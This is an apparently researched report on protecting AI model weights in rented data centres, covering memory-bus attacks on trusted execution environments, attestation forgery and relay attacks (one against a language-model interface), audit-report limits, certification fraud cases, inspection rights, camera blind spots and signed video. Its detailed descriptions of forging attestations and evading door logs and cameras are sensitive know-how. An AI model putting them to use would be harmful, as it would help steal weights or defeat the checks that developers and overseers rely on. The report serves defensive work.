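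The same post states that Nitro has no memory encryption and does not help against an AWS insider with physical access. But AWS, which is in a better position to know, says the memory of its virtual machines is always encrypted on Graviton2 and on recent AMD and Intel processors. The post could still be right about insiders, because the WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks all succeeded against encrypted memory.

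As of October 2025, nobody had found evidence of criminals or spies using TEE.fail (The Hacker News, 2025). Anyone using it to steal from a cloud provider would still have to get the equipment past the guards and attach it to the right server.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one stolen secret

A thief who steals the decryption key for one model can decrypt that model, while one who steals an attestation key can sign false statements about what a machine is and what software it is running. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that had Intel's highest trust status. They could then forge attestations on any processor without using a trusted execution environment.

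A forged attestation undermines confidential inference when the key server decides whether to release the decryption key for the weights. Suppose an attacker has already copied the encrypted weights from storage, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker can. The attacker sends the key server a forged attestation describing a genuine Intel TEE that runs the developer's approved loader. The signature is valid and the measurements match, so the key server sends the key. The attacker then decrypts the weights on an ordinary computer, without touching the server that was running the model.

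If the key server accepts any genuine Intel machine in good standing, the attacker can buy a server and extract its attestation key at home instead of taking one from the provider's data centre. The provider's guards couldn't prevent this, and it wouldn't appear in the provider's entry records. To close this gap, a developer can accept attestations only from processors it knows to be in a guarded building, or require proof of cloud, which ties an attestation to a named provider's hardware.

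An attacker can keep using a stolen attestation key, on new models and against other developers, until Intel revokes it or key servers stop accepting it. This makes it useful for longer than a stolen decryption key, which a developer can make useless for new weights by encrypting them under a new key. Someone has to notice the theft before the attestation key can be blocked, and the server it came from continues to work normally. Revocation also can't recover weights that the attacker has already decrypted.

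Forged attestations from the main processor also undermine accelerator attestation. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that NVIDIA's system relies on a confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, so an attacker who can fake the virtual machine can exploit that reliance. NVIDIA's accelerators sign their own attestation reports, but *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* notes that these reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine. An attacker can therefore present a valid report from a genuine accelerator elsewhere alongside a forged report from the main processor.

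This is a relay attack, and Chuang and colleagues carried it out on two applications, one of them an interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. The team did not have to break the accelerator's own encryption. A user could see a successful check and believe their conversation was private when the operator could read all of it.

### What the chip makers promise

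The manufacturers did not treat these attacks as faults they needed to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigation.

Intel said of both WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering, when an attacker has physical access. It cited a 2021 publication in which it had already stated this limit. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the newer attack did not change its position, even though the attack extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6.

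Intel offers a partial defence on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, where customers can turn on an integrity check for extra protection against attacks that manipulate memory, such as Battering RAM. TEE.fail, which only observes memory traffic, affects the same generations of processor. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update, so they expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They recommended software countermeasures, but The Hacker News reports that these are likely to be expensive.

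NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* treats physical attacks as out of scope, but *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes NVIDIA as claiming protection from cloud providers and "anyone with physical access to the servers". A developer deciding how far to trust the hardware should rely on the threat model, which is the more cautious of the two statements.

The manufacturers' position is defensible because they designed server TEEs for guarded buildings, where a hacked host or a dishonest administrator is a much more common danger than someone tampering with the circuit board. Even so, Moore, a security specialist with more than 30 years' experience quoted in the same article, was surprised that Intel and AMD ruled out physical access so broadly.

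A developer that doubts its provider faces a circular argument. The provider says the hardware protects the weights from people in the building, while the manufacturer says the hardware is safe as long as the provider keeps dangerous people away from it. Intel acknowledges this when it advises that customers "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". To do so, a developer needs to know where the servers are and who can reach them.

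### Which visitors remain dangerous

Encrypted memory still stops many people who could steal weights from an ordinary server. A cleaner who takes a memory module gets nothing useful, and neither does an administrator who copies the memory over the network. The remaining attackers need special equipment and time alone with the right machine. An attack like TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system. A technician and an administrator working together might manage such an attack, as might an executive who can direct both.

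*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls this kind of attack "loud" because several people would have to take part, and any of them might leave traces or talk. Fitting a device between a memory module and its slot would also normally require shutting the server down. The developer would see the server go offline, although servers also go offline for routine repairs.

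Entry records can help distinguish a theft from a repair. When a server's memory is encrypted, someone can't read the weights just by walking past, so the developer doesn't have to investigate every visit to the room. It can concentrate on visits in which somebody had time to open one of its servers, especially around an unexplained shutdown. A seal on the case, or a sensor that detects when it is opened, would narrow the search further. But the developer can narrow the search this way only if the provider has truthfully told it which racks hold its machines and has recorded everyone who went near them.

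## Audit reports, contract rights and site inspections

Few customers see their provider's entry records or a plan of its racks. Most rely on a report by an auditor who has seen some of this material. In the technology industry, this is usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. A certified public accountant must sign it, and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, sets the rules for it. Anthropic requires independent audits of the vendors that host its data or infrastructure, and the value of that requirement depends on what such an audit can detect.

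### A SOC 2 audit from start to finish

The provider first describes its own system, including the services and buildings the report will cover and the controls it operates there. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a rule that staff cancel a badge within a day of its owner leaving the company. The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) set the goals, which include restricting physical access, but the provider chooses the controls that are supposed to meet them. Two data centres can therefore pass with different entry procedures.

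The provider also chooses and pays the auditor. In a Type I audit, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), which covers the AI evaluation organisation's testing platform, applies only to August 1, 2025. In a Type II audit, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often a year. A Type II report on the data-centre company Digital Realty covers 18 sites in Germany for all of 2023.

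To test a control, the auditor can question staff, watch a procedure, inspect documents or repeat the control to see if the result is the same. For physical access, the auditor might pick 25 people who received badges during the year and look for an approved request for each. They might also check, for a sample of former employees, whether each badge stopped working on the day its holder left. On a site visit, they might watch a guard check someone's identity. Asking questions is the weakest method. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that in a rushed audit the examiner may take the client's word on matters that need more thorough tests.

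The Type II report contains the auditor's opinion, the provider's description and a list of the tests with their results, including any exceptions (cases in which a control failed). An opinion can be favourable despite a few exceptions. Management can add its own explanation of the exceptions, but the auditor may not have checked it. In the report on CDCK (2026), the company behind the Discourse forum software, the auditor states that it did not test management's responses.

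Customers normally read all this under a confidentiality agreement, because auditors restrict SOC 2 reports to parties who know enough about the system to understand them. A developer may therefore know much more about its provider than it can disclose publicly.

The developer should first check whether the report covers the building that houses its servers. An earlier report, CDCK (2024), explains that the company uses subcontractors for data-centre and cloud hosting. The 2026 auditor did not examine the subcontractors' services or controls, an exclusion that accountants call a carve-out. A customer of CDCK could therefore learn almost nothing from that auditor's report about who can open the servers. When a cloud provider rents space in another company's building, as Google sometimes does, a developer may need the building operator's report as well.

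An audit report also covers only a past period. A report on 2023 reaches customers in 2024, and by June it leaves almost six months uncovered. Providers often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed. Nobody audits this letter, so it leaves the developer relying on the provider's own word, which the audit was meant to replace.

### ISO 27001 and FedRAMP

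ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An independent certification body audits how the provider identifies risks, chooses safeguards and corrects its failures. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. An annex to the standard lists safeguards for physical entry and for monitoring the premises, and the provider declares which of them apply. The customer usually receives the certificate and perhaps this declaration, but no list of tests, so the customer can't tell how many door records the auditor checked, if any.

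FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies. Its established route is more prescriptive than SOC 2, because an assessor tests the provider against a fixed set of controls rather than controls the provider wrote. The provider must then submit evidence every month and be reassessed every year. But as with SOC 2, the provider typically hires the assessor, and a private developer may not get to read the full file, which is meant for the agencies.

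FedRAMP takes its controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency. Three of these controls deal most directly with who enters a building.

| NIST control | What the organisation must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| PE-3, physical access control | Verify that each person has authorisation before letting them in; control entry and exit with guards or access devices; keep access logs; escort visitors; secure keys and change them when necessary | Which doors the logs cover; when visitors need an escort |
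| PE-6, monitoring physical access | Watch for physical security incidents and respond to them; review the access logs regularly and after suspicious events | How often to review the logs; which events count |
| PE-8, visitor access records | Keep records of visitors, review them and report anomalies | How long to keep the records; how often to review them; who receives the reports |

FedRAMP fills in some of the right-hand column. Its baselines for the current revision of the catalogue require a provider to review access logs and visitor records at least monthly and to keep the visitor records for at least a year.

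NIST does not count people with permanent access as visitors, so a technician with a permanent badge needs no escort under PE-3 and appears only in the badge log, not in the visitor records. For the most sensitive systems, NIST adds separate authorisation and monitoring for the rooms that contain the equipment. It also offers optional measures such as video surveillance and protection against hardware tampering. None of the three controls requires the provider to give its logs to anyone outside, so the person who reviews them each month may report to the manager a developer is worried about.

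### What the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to examine

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published guidelines for auditing AI companies and their suppliers in June 2026. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) tells auditors to confirm that a provider undergoes an independent assessment at least once a year, and to check whether it gives users access to reports of the findings. Many of the guidelines come from the Alliance's older Cloud Controls Matrix, which also has controls on entry to data centres and on logging physical access.

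The same guidelines tell auditors to check whether senior management oversees the independence of these assessments. This makes sense if the danger is a careless department that wants a lenient auditor, but if the danger is an executive, it puts the adversary in charge of the auditor's independence.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to obtain reports such as SOC 2 Type II or ISO 27001 and confirm that they cover the infrastructure used for training and deployment. If a model developer rents that infrastructure, its auditor will probably just read the cloud provider's SOC 2 report, in which case the developer's audit adds no new evidence about physical access.

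Under the guidelines for model providers, the auditor should also get a complete list of the models developed during the period and cross-check it against training logs and deployment records before choosing which models to examine. An auditor applying this to a data centre would compare the list of entries with another record of who was there before drawing a sample.

### How much a sample can reveal

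Suppose a data centre recorded 10,000 entries in a year, 40 of which are false, and the auditor picks 25 at random. Each pick has a 99.6% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 25 are genuine is about 0.996 to the power of 25, or 90.5%. The auditor has about a 9.5% chance of drawing at least one false record. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 720.

| False records among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 25 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
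|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 9,500 |
| 4 | 1% | about 5,270 |
| 40 | 9.5% | about 720 |
| 400 | 64% | about 74 |

One visit may be enough to attach a device to a server, so the first row probably best represents a theft of model weights. At that rate, the auditor would have to read nearly the whole log.

Auditors use small samples because they want to know whether a control generally works, and a sample of 25 is reasonable for that. If all 25 records are genuine, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 11% of all the records are false. This would rule out a data centre where guards routinely wave people through, but a log of 10,000 entries could still contain a thousand false ones.

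Even 9.5% is too high, because the auditor may not recognise a false record on seeing it. If an intruder borrowed a technician's badge, the auditor will find an approved request for that technician's access and pass the entry. The auditor could detect the mistake only with an independent source, such as camera footage or confirmation from the technician's employer that she was on holiday. If the auditor has such a source for only one entry in ten, the chance of catching at least one of the 40 false records falls to about 1%.

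An auditor cannot sample a deleted record. If an insider removes the 40 entries instead of falsifying them, the auditor receives a list of 9,960 genuine entries and could check them all without finding a problem. A careful auditor tests whether the list is complete, for example by watching an administrator run the search that produces it. This prevents the administrator from trimming the list afterwards, but the search can't return entries already deleted from the database. A tamper-evident log could show that entries were missing, but not if the system had never recorded them.

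A clean SOC 2 report should lower a developer's estimate of the chance of undisclosed access, but perhaps not by much. The report is better evidence on other questions. For example, an auditor who finds that the provider cancels former employees' badges on time has good reason to think that a dismissed technician can't get back in with an old badge.

### The AiNET certificate

Sampling matters only if an audit took place. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Center Company CEO Indicted for Major Fraud and Making False Statements*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission paid about $10.7 million between 2012 and 2018 to use a data centre in Beltsville, Maryland. In 2024, a grand jury indicted Deepak Jain, who was chief executive of the data centre's operator, AiNET, on six counts of major fraud and one of making false statements.

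Prosecutors alleged that Jain, AiNET's chief executive, created an entity called Uptime Council, which claimed to inspect and audit data centres. He then allegedly drafted letters from it certifying AiNET's data centre as Tier IV, the highest rating for reliability, availability and security. During the contract, the SEC had problems with the data centre's security, cooling and power, all of which the rating was supposed to cover. SEC OIG's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026), a summary by the SEC's inspector general, adds that five years after the first letters, Jain had an employee send the SEC an updated letter with further misrepresentations.

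The criminal case did not go to trial. On January 21, 2026, prosecutors filed a deferred prosecution agreement that requires the defendant to pay the SEC $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty, and to do 150 hours of community service. Under such an agreement, prosecutors suspend the charges and normally drop them if the defendant meets the conditions, so it is not a conviction.

The Justice Department announced on August 24, 2026 that AiNET and Jain had also agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle civil allegations, according to GRC Report. NDTV's *Indian Origin Ex-CEO Pays $1.8 Million To Resolve Case Of False Claims* reports that the government alleged Uptime Council was not an operating company and had never inspected the site. The government also alleged that the data centre did not meet even Tier III, the level the SEC required.

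Davis (2026), Jain's lawyer, disputes the government's account of the contract in *The Justice Department in its press release allowed the SEC to hide*. He states that no data was lost and that the SEC inspected the data centre before awarding the contract, then renewed it every year. He speaks for the defence, but if he is right about the inspection, the SEC visited the building and still accepted it, which complicates the lesson that customers should inspect sites themselves.

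The SEC might have done better to investigate the certifier. It could have asked who inspected the site and which other data centres Uptime Council had certified. A developer can similarly check a SOC 2 auditor's licence and get the report directly from the audit firm. These checks would help against forged papers whether they came from an outsider using the provider's name or, as alleged here, from the person who ran the provider.

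### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells software for obtaining security certifications. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, the anonymous author deepdelver accused the company, in *Delve* (2026), of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without proper work. Deepdelver also alleged that Delve's "US-based auditors" were Indian firms operating through American shell companies.

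Delve disputed the allegations. According to 1 Smart Business Story's *The Delve Scandal*, it said the reports looked alike because they used standard industry templates. Several customers nonetheless said they were moving to competitors, and Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, parted ways with it. Delve later said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free re-audits, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP. Co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards.

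This admission is far from a confession to fraud, and the main accuser remains anonymous. There is no public sign of a criminal charge, lawsuit or court ruling over the allegations. 1 Smart Business Story names customers that are software companies, such as Lovable, not operators of the data centres that host large AI models. The case is therefore weak evidence about the audits of Amazon or Google. It is more relevant to a developer that rents from a young cloud company, or shares its model weights with a smaller vendor that has a certificate.

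IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable.

Accountants were already worried about SOC 2 audits before the accusations against Delve. In a February article in the Journal of Accountancy, Terry O'Brien of the audit company Schellman described SOC 2 reports so similar that among any five, only the client's logo differed. Vendors that promise a report within weeks put pressure on auditors to work faster. Some also refer clients to the auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep the vendor happy.

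The AICPA has since tightened its supervision. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that an audit firm breaks professional standards if it ignores each client's particular risks and so produces identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Reviewers who suspect this may compare several of the firm's audits, often about five. The extra scrutiny of firms that do SOC 2 work was due to begin in June 2026.

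These reviewers are other accountants, and a firm must be reviewed only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). They can catch an auditor who did not do the work, but they are unlikely to catch a provider that gave an honest auditor a doctored list of entries, because the auditor's files would look normal.

### Who has a right to inspect

AWS refuses to give customers tours of its data centres, but banks in the European Union can get broader access through their contracts. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial companies, along with their technology suppliers. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, its contract must give the financial company unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must cooperate with inspections by the company's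 own staff, anyone the company appoints, and its financial supervisor.

Under DORA, if an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on a different form of assurance. The contract must name the regions or countries where the supplier provides the service and keeps the data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. DORA doesn't require the contract to identify the building.

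Financial companies that share a supplier can organise a pooled audit. They agree on what to examine, appoint a joint team and share the costs and findings, so the supplier deals with one visit instead of dozens. European institutions have done this through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. Pooling works well for checking facilities all customers depend on, such as the gates and badge system, but less well for checking one customer's racks.

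The detailed rules under DORA also allow a financial company to use its supplier's certificates and audit reports, but for critical or important functions it must not rely on them alone over time. EU regulators evidently consider a SOC 2 report useful but not enough on its own for a bank's payment system. A model developer should probably require at least as much assurance for its weights.

The EU's financial supervisors can directly inspect the financial sector's most important technology suppliers. In November 2025, they designated 19 companies for this oversight, including the European businesses of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors focus on the stability of the financial sector, so a developer can't expect them to look for a device attached to one of its servers.

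### Whether a model developer could get the same terms

A model developer is not a financial company, so DORA gives it no right to inspect its cloud provider. It can still ask for the same rights in its contract. A provider would probably refuse a small developer, but a developer that spends billions of dollars with a provider has more bargaining power than most banks. The provider has also had to work out how to admit inspectors for its financial customers, so it would find it harder to argue that inspections are impossible.

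AWS refuses tours because of the risk to other customers' machines. That reason is much less persuasive if the developer rents an entire building or a separate locked hall, as a very large developer might. A provider may also worry that an inspector will reveal the site's location or carry out the kind of attack the developer fears. Escorts and background checks would reduce that danger, but an escort who works for the provider also controls what the inspector sees.

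Developers could share an inspector, as banks do. Banks also compete with each other, so rivalry alone shouldn't prevent it. But a shared inspector would learn where several companies keep their most valuable models, which would make the inspector an attractive target for bribery. Developers might prefer to share an inspector only for the building's general security and send their own people to look at the racks.

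A bank might have stronger rights against a cloud provider than the developer whose model it uses. If the bank depends on the model for a critical function, the developer becomes the bank's technology supplier and the cloud provider a subcontractor. EU rules on subcontracting then require that the bank get the same access and inspection rights from the cloud provider as from the developer. The bank would use these rights to protect its own service and data, but a developer negotiating with a cloud provider could point to this obligation and ask to be included.

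The terms of an inspection right matter as much as having one. With a month's notice, the provider can fix or hide problems, and an insider can remove a device and put it back later. An unannounced visit to a hall the developer chooses is a better test. The inspector should bring the serial numbers of the servers the developer believes it is using, and check for missing or undisclosed machines.

An inspector can also create a record that the provider doesn't control. Suppose she notes the exact times of 20 passages through the doors, and the developer asks for the entry log a month later. If the system randomly misses one passage in ten, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of hers will be absent. Finding all 20 in the log would be good evidence that the door readers work. It would be much weaker evidence against selective deletion by an insider, who would take care to leave the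 inspector's entries in place.

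## Door records, camera coverage and seals

An inspector tests a data centre's door readers on the day of the visit. For the rest of the year, the developer has to rely on records of other people's visits. Suppose a technician comes at night to replace a failed memory module in one of the developer's servers. He passes several checks between the gate and the rack, and most of them create a record that the provider holds.

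### The records one visit leaves

| Step | Record | Who creates it | Who could alter it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and lobby | Badge number and time | Badge system, guards | Administrators of the badge system | Passengers in a vehicle; a borrowed badge |
| Biometric check | A match with a stored iris or fingerprint | Scanner | Staff who enrol people | An accomplice enrolled under another name |
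| Two-door entry | One passage, sometimes with a weight | Door controller | Staff who can override the doors | People who use an emergency exit |
| Escort | Names of the visitor and escort, with times | Reception or the escort | The same people | What the visitor did; contractors who need no escort |
| Cage lock | The card or key that opened the cage | Electronic lock or key cabinet | The lock's administrator | Copied keys; a cage door left open |
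| Work ticket | The reason for the visit and the machine concerned | Technician or manager | Anyone with editing rights | Extra work during a genuine repair |
| Video | Images of the places in view | Cameras and a recorder | Administrators of the recorder | Anything out of view or already deleted |

Google checks permissions at a badge reader at every access point and scans the irises of people entering the building, which makes a borrowed badge much less useful. The scanner compares each iris with one that staff stored earlier. An insider who runs enrolment could store an accomplice's iris under a real employee's name, and the accomplice would then pass every scan.

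An intruder can also follow someone through an open door. Google forbids this and makes each door close before the next person can badge in. Other data centres use a mantrap, a small room between two doors that holds one person at a time. According to *Protecting Data Centers With Layered Physical Security and Mantraps*, the most sophisticated mantraps also weigh the person, and one locked in a visitor who had carried a box in and was leaving without it. But a device that fits between a memory module and its slot weighs far less than a box, so a scale might not detect that a technician had left one behind.

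Emergency exits bypass these checks because people must be able to leave without a badge. Someone inside can open one for an accomplice without creating an entry in the badge log. The door should set off an alarm, but whoever answers the alarm also decides how to record it. During an evacuation, dozens of people leave without badging out, so an unmatched entry or exit that day is no longer a sign of an intruder.

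Electricians, cooling engineers and cleaners also need regular access. If the provider gives a maintenance company one badge for its employees to share, the log can identify the company but not the person. Contractors also have good reasons to be in unusual places at night, so their visits are hard to distinguish from suspicious ones.

The work ticket is probably the most useful of these records to a developer because it connects a visit to a particular machine. An entry to the cage without a ticket needs an explanation, and so does a ticket for a server that had no fault. But a manager who can send a technician to the rack can usually also write a ticket to justify the visit.

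According to Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center*, Google also removes or disables exposed ports at the rack, locks the remaining ones in firmware and monitors storage media for tampering. These measures would stop a visitor with a USB stick, but the memory attacks of 2025 went through the memory slots inside the case.

Even a hash-tree log of all these records would omit a visit that nobody recorded. A camera can show a visitor who left no trace in the other records, if it was pointed at the right place.

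### What the cameras have in view

A developer can learn very little from a provider's statement that cameras cover the server room. The developer also needs to know which doors and which sides of the racks are in view, how detailed the images are, when the cameras record and how long the provider keeps the footage.

Security engineers measure image detail in pixels per metre, the number of pixels that span one metre of the scene. This number falls with distance from the camera. IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), an international standard for planning camera systems, replaced six older classes of detail with the seven below. The last column shows the widest scene that a 4K camera, whose image is 3,840 pixels across, can cover in each class.

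| Class | Pixels per metre | What the images are good for | Width covered by a 4K camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | Objects and their movements, in an overview | 192 m |
| Outline | 40 | The outline of objects and their movements | 96 m |
| Discern | 80 | Discerning objects and their movements | 48 m |
| Perceive | 125 | Perceiving objects and their movements | 31 m |
| Characterise | 250 | A person's type, gait and actions | 15 m |
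| Validate | 500 | Many automatic face-recognition systems, for known people | 7.7 m |
| Scrutinise | 1,500 | Identification, at a quality derived from passport photographs | 2.6 m |

The 2014 edition of IEC 62676-4, a video surveillance standard, claimed that 250 pixels per metre could identify a person beyond reasonable doubt. Euro Security's *IEC 62676-4:2025 Sets a New Benchmark for Video Surveillance Systems* (2026) traces this claim to analogue television. Forensic experts objected that no image allows identification without any doubt, and that poor light, compression and motion blur reduce an image's value as evidence. A developer should therefore ask for the number of pixels per metre, because a provider that promises "identification" under the old standard may only be offering enough detail to show what somebody was doing.

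In an example aisle 12 metres long and 1.2 metres wide, a row of racks stands along one side. Each rack is 60 centimetres wide and 2 metres tall, with a solid door hinged on the left. A 4K camera hangs at each end of the aisle, centred between its sides and 2.6 metres above the floor. The width of each camera's view is twice the distance from the camera. At a rack halfway along the aisle, 6 metres from each camera, the view is 12 metres wide, with 320 pixels per metre. This is enough to show what a technician is doing but too little for face recognition, which requires the person to be within about 3.8 metres of a camera.

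The technician opens the rack's door to a right angle. The door sticks out 60 centimetres, across half the aisle, and hides the space in front of the rack from the camera on the left. He is still in view of the camera on the right until he opens the door of the next rack to the right, which blocks that camera too. The two doors enclose a space 60 centimetres wide and 60 centimetres deep. A camera looking over either door can show only the part of this space more than about 1.94 metres above the floor.

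A technician of ordinary height could stand in the stall and remove a drive from the front of a server without appearing on either camera. Opening the case would be harder to hide, because he would normally slide the server out to reach the memory. If the server were 76 centimetres deep, its front would project about 16 centimetres past the doors, and he would have to stand in the open part of the aisle. The footage would then show that he had opened a server, though perhaps not what he did inside it.

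Many racks have perforated doors, and a camera might pick up a shape through the holes. A third camera directly above would remove the blind spot, but it would have to cover every rack, or at least every rack the developer uses. Neither of the two cameras shows the back of the racks, where most of the cables are, so the aisle behind them needs cameras too.

Footage can also have gaps in time. Some systems record only when an event triggers them. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second passes through a one-metre doorway in about 0.7 seconds, so a camera that stores one frame per second could miss them. If the provider deletes footage after 90 days, a developer that finds a stolen copy of its model six months after the theft will have no footage to check. Keeping all footage is expensive, because one camera recording at 8 megabits per second produces about 86 gigabytes a day, or 32 terabytes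 a year, and a data centre may have hundreds. A developer could more reasonably ask for a year's footage from the few cameras that cover its own racks.

### How a camera signs its video

An administrator of the recording system could cut half an hour from the footage or replace it with a quiet half hour from the night before. Signed video makes such changes detectable. ONVIF, an industry forum for network cameras and other security products, describes a common method in its *Media Signing Specification* (2026).

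The camera needs a private key, which should stay inside secure hardware, and a certificate that authenticates the matching public key. *Signed video*, by the camera manufacturer Axis, describes a similar system that ties the signature to the camera's unique ID, so a valid signature points to one particular camera.

Compressed video is stored in groups of frames. Each group starts with a complete image, and the following frames mostly store changes from it. The camera hashes the complete image to get a value *a*. For each later frame *F* in the group, it computes H(*a*, H(*F*)), the hash of *a* together with the frame's own hash. This binds every frame to its own group, so an editor can't reuse a genuine frame from another night.

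When the group ends, the camera hashes the list of frame hashes. It adds the start and end times, a running counter and the hash of the first image in the previous group. It then signs this data and inserts it into the video, where ordinary players ignore it. At 25 frames per second, a two-second group contains 50 frames, which can share one signature. ONVIF recommends splitting any group that lasts longer than five seconds so that viewers don't wait too long for a signature.

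To check the footage, the developer gets the manufacturer's root certificate from a trusted source outside the video. The developer's software uses it to verify the camera's certificate, then extracts the public key and checks the signature on each group of frames. The software also recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed ones. If a group doesn't match, the list of individual hashes can show which frames someone changed or removed.

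If an insider cuts out the 30 seconds in which a technician opens a server, the counter will jump, and the first group after the cut will contain the hash of a deleted image. Footage inserted to fill the gap won't match the next group either. The insider could instead strip out every signature. The video would still play normally, but the software would report it as unsigned. Axis' *Signed Video*, a guide for programmers, shows that signing is a setting somebody has to switch on, so an insider with the camera's password could presumably switch it off. The developer must therefore treat unsigned video as a failed check.

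The common standard for signed video is still new. ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on* describes the specification as a release candidate, with a final version due at the end of 2026. The specification covers video but not sound. Developers have to trust both the manufacturer, whose certificates are the root of trust, and the hardware that holds the camera's key.

An outsider who breaks into the recorder can't forge the camera's signatures. But the camera signs whatever it films, so an insider who can reach it can get misleading footage signed by moving the camera to a similar aisle or playing an old recording on a screen in front of the lens.

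### Checking that the scene is real

The developer can detect replayed footage by sending a random number to a display fixed in the aisle and checking that the number appears in the signed video within a few seconds. An earlier recording can't contain that number. An insider could still put an identical display in a different aisle, so a better challenge would use something difficult to move, such as the lights along the developer's racks. A blinking light on a server could also help link the video to a particular attested machine.

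In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023), Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues tested a challenge that covers a whole room without a camera. They put two antennas, 20 motorised metal mirrors and some empty drums in a steel container 6 metres long. Radio waves travelling between the antennas bounce off the mirrors, walls and drums, so the signal that arrives depends on where everything is.

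An inspector visits once to set up the system. She tries many random combinations of mirror positions, secretly records the signal for each and has the room sealed. After she leaves, she sends the host a combination from her list, and he must quickly return a matching signal. She uses each combination only once. She can also mix in combinations whose signals she doesn't know, because the host can't tell which ones she can check.

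Moving a drum by about a millimetre changed the signal enough to detect. Tobisch and colleagues estimate that the mirrors have more than 10<sup>18</sup> usefully different combinations. At 0.4 seconds each, recording them all would take over 12 billion years. An attacker could more realistically train a neural network to predict the signals. Extrapolating from their tests, the researchers estimate that this would require about 11 million examples, or roughly eight weeks of continuous measurement. The version with 20 mirrors might protect a room for only a couple of months, though adding mirrors would slow the attack.

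Tobisch and colleagues list data centres among the possible uses, but their container held drums that nobody needed to move. Technicians and repairs would disturb the signal in an ordinary server room. The method would better suit a locked hall that people enter only a few times a year, with an inspector present to record new signals after each visit.

Overlapping cameras are a simpler check. If two cameras film the same technician from different directions, an insider has to fake both views, with the same movements at the same moments. The second camera also keeps recording if the first one fails.

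The developer can then compare the footage with other records. Suppose its own monitoring shows that a server went offline at 02:14 and returned at 02:33. The door log should contain an entry before 02:14, the ticket should name that server, and the video should show one person at its rack. The rack's power meter should show a drop at about the same time. A provider insider might falsify all four of these records, but he can't edit the developer's record of when its server stopped responding. He has to invent a visit that fits that record or explain the outage another way.

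### Letting a customer watch

A provider has good reasons to refuse a live feed. The cameras may show other customers' equipment, guards' routines and employees' faces. A connection that lets a developer watch from outside also gives hackers another way in.

The Verkada breach shows that this danger is real. Verkada is an American company that sells cameras and manages their video over the internet. In March 2021, hackers gained access to an administrator account and could watch live feeds from its customers, including hospitals, prisons and schools. According to press reports at the time, they could reach about 150,000 cameras.

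Verkada's central system gave one account access to many customers' cameras. A feed from a few cameras inside one developer's cage would expose much less if someone hacked it. The case is a stronger argument against sending everyone's video through a single service than against giving a customer any footage. But even a limited feed could help a burglar plan a break-in.

Blurring other customers' racks would protect their privacy, but altering signed video makes the signature check fail. The provider would do better to aim the cameras so that only the developer's racks are in view.

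The provider could also keep the footage on site and send the developer only the signed hashes as the camera produces them, which reveal nothing about the images. If a dispute arises, an inspector can visit, watch the relevant footage and check it against the hashes the developer already holds. The provider couldn't alter the footage in the meantime without being caught. It could still delete the footage and blame a broken disk, so the contract would need to specify what happens if footage is lost.

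In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes that data centres combine remote attestation with verifiable entry controls and tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access. He acknowledges that this needs more research and precise technical standards. Nuclear inspectors have used cameras in this way for decades.

### Cameras in nuclear facilities

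The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't secretly divert nuclear material to weapons. It has to place its equipment in buildings that belong to the state or company it is checking. The agency collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world, and it has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

The IAEA's newer cameras sit in housings that reveal tampering. Three layers of cryptography protect the images, and a secure component inside the camera encloses the optical sensor and critical electronics. An insider who opened the housing to feed in false pictures would have to get past several barriers without leaving a trace. Long-lasting batteries keep the camera running without outside power, so the host can't create a gap in the recording by cutting the electricity.

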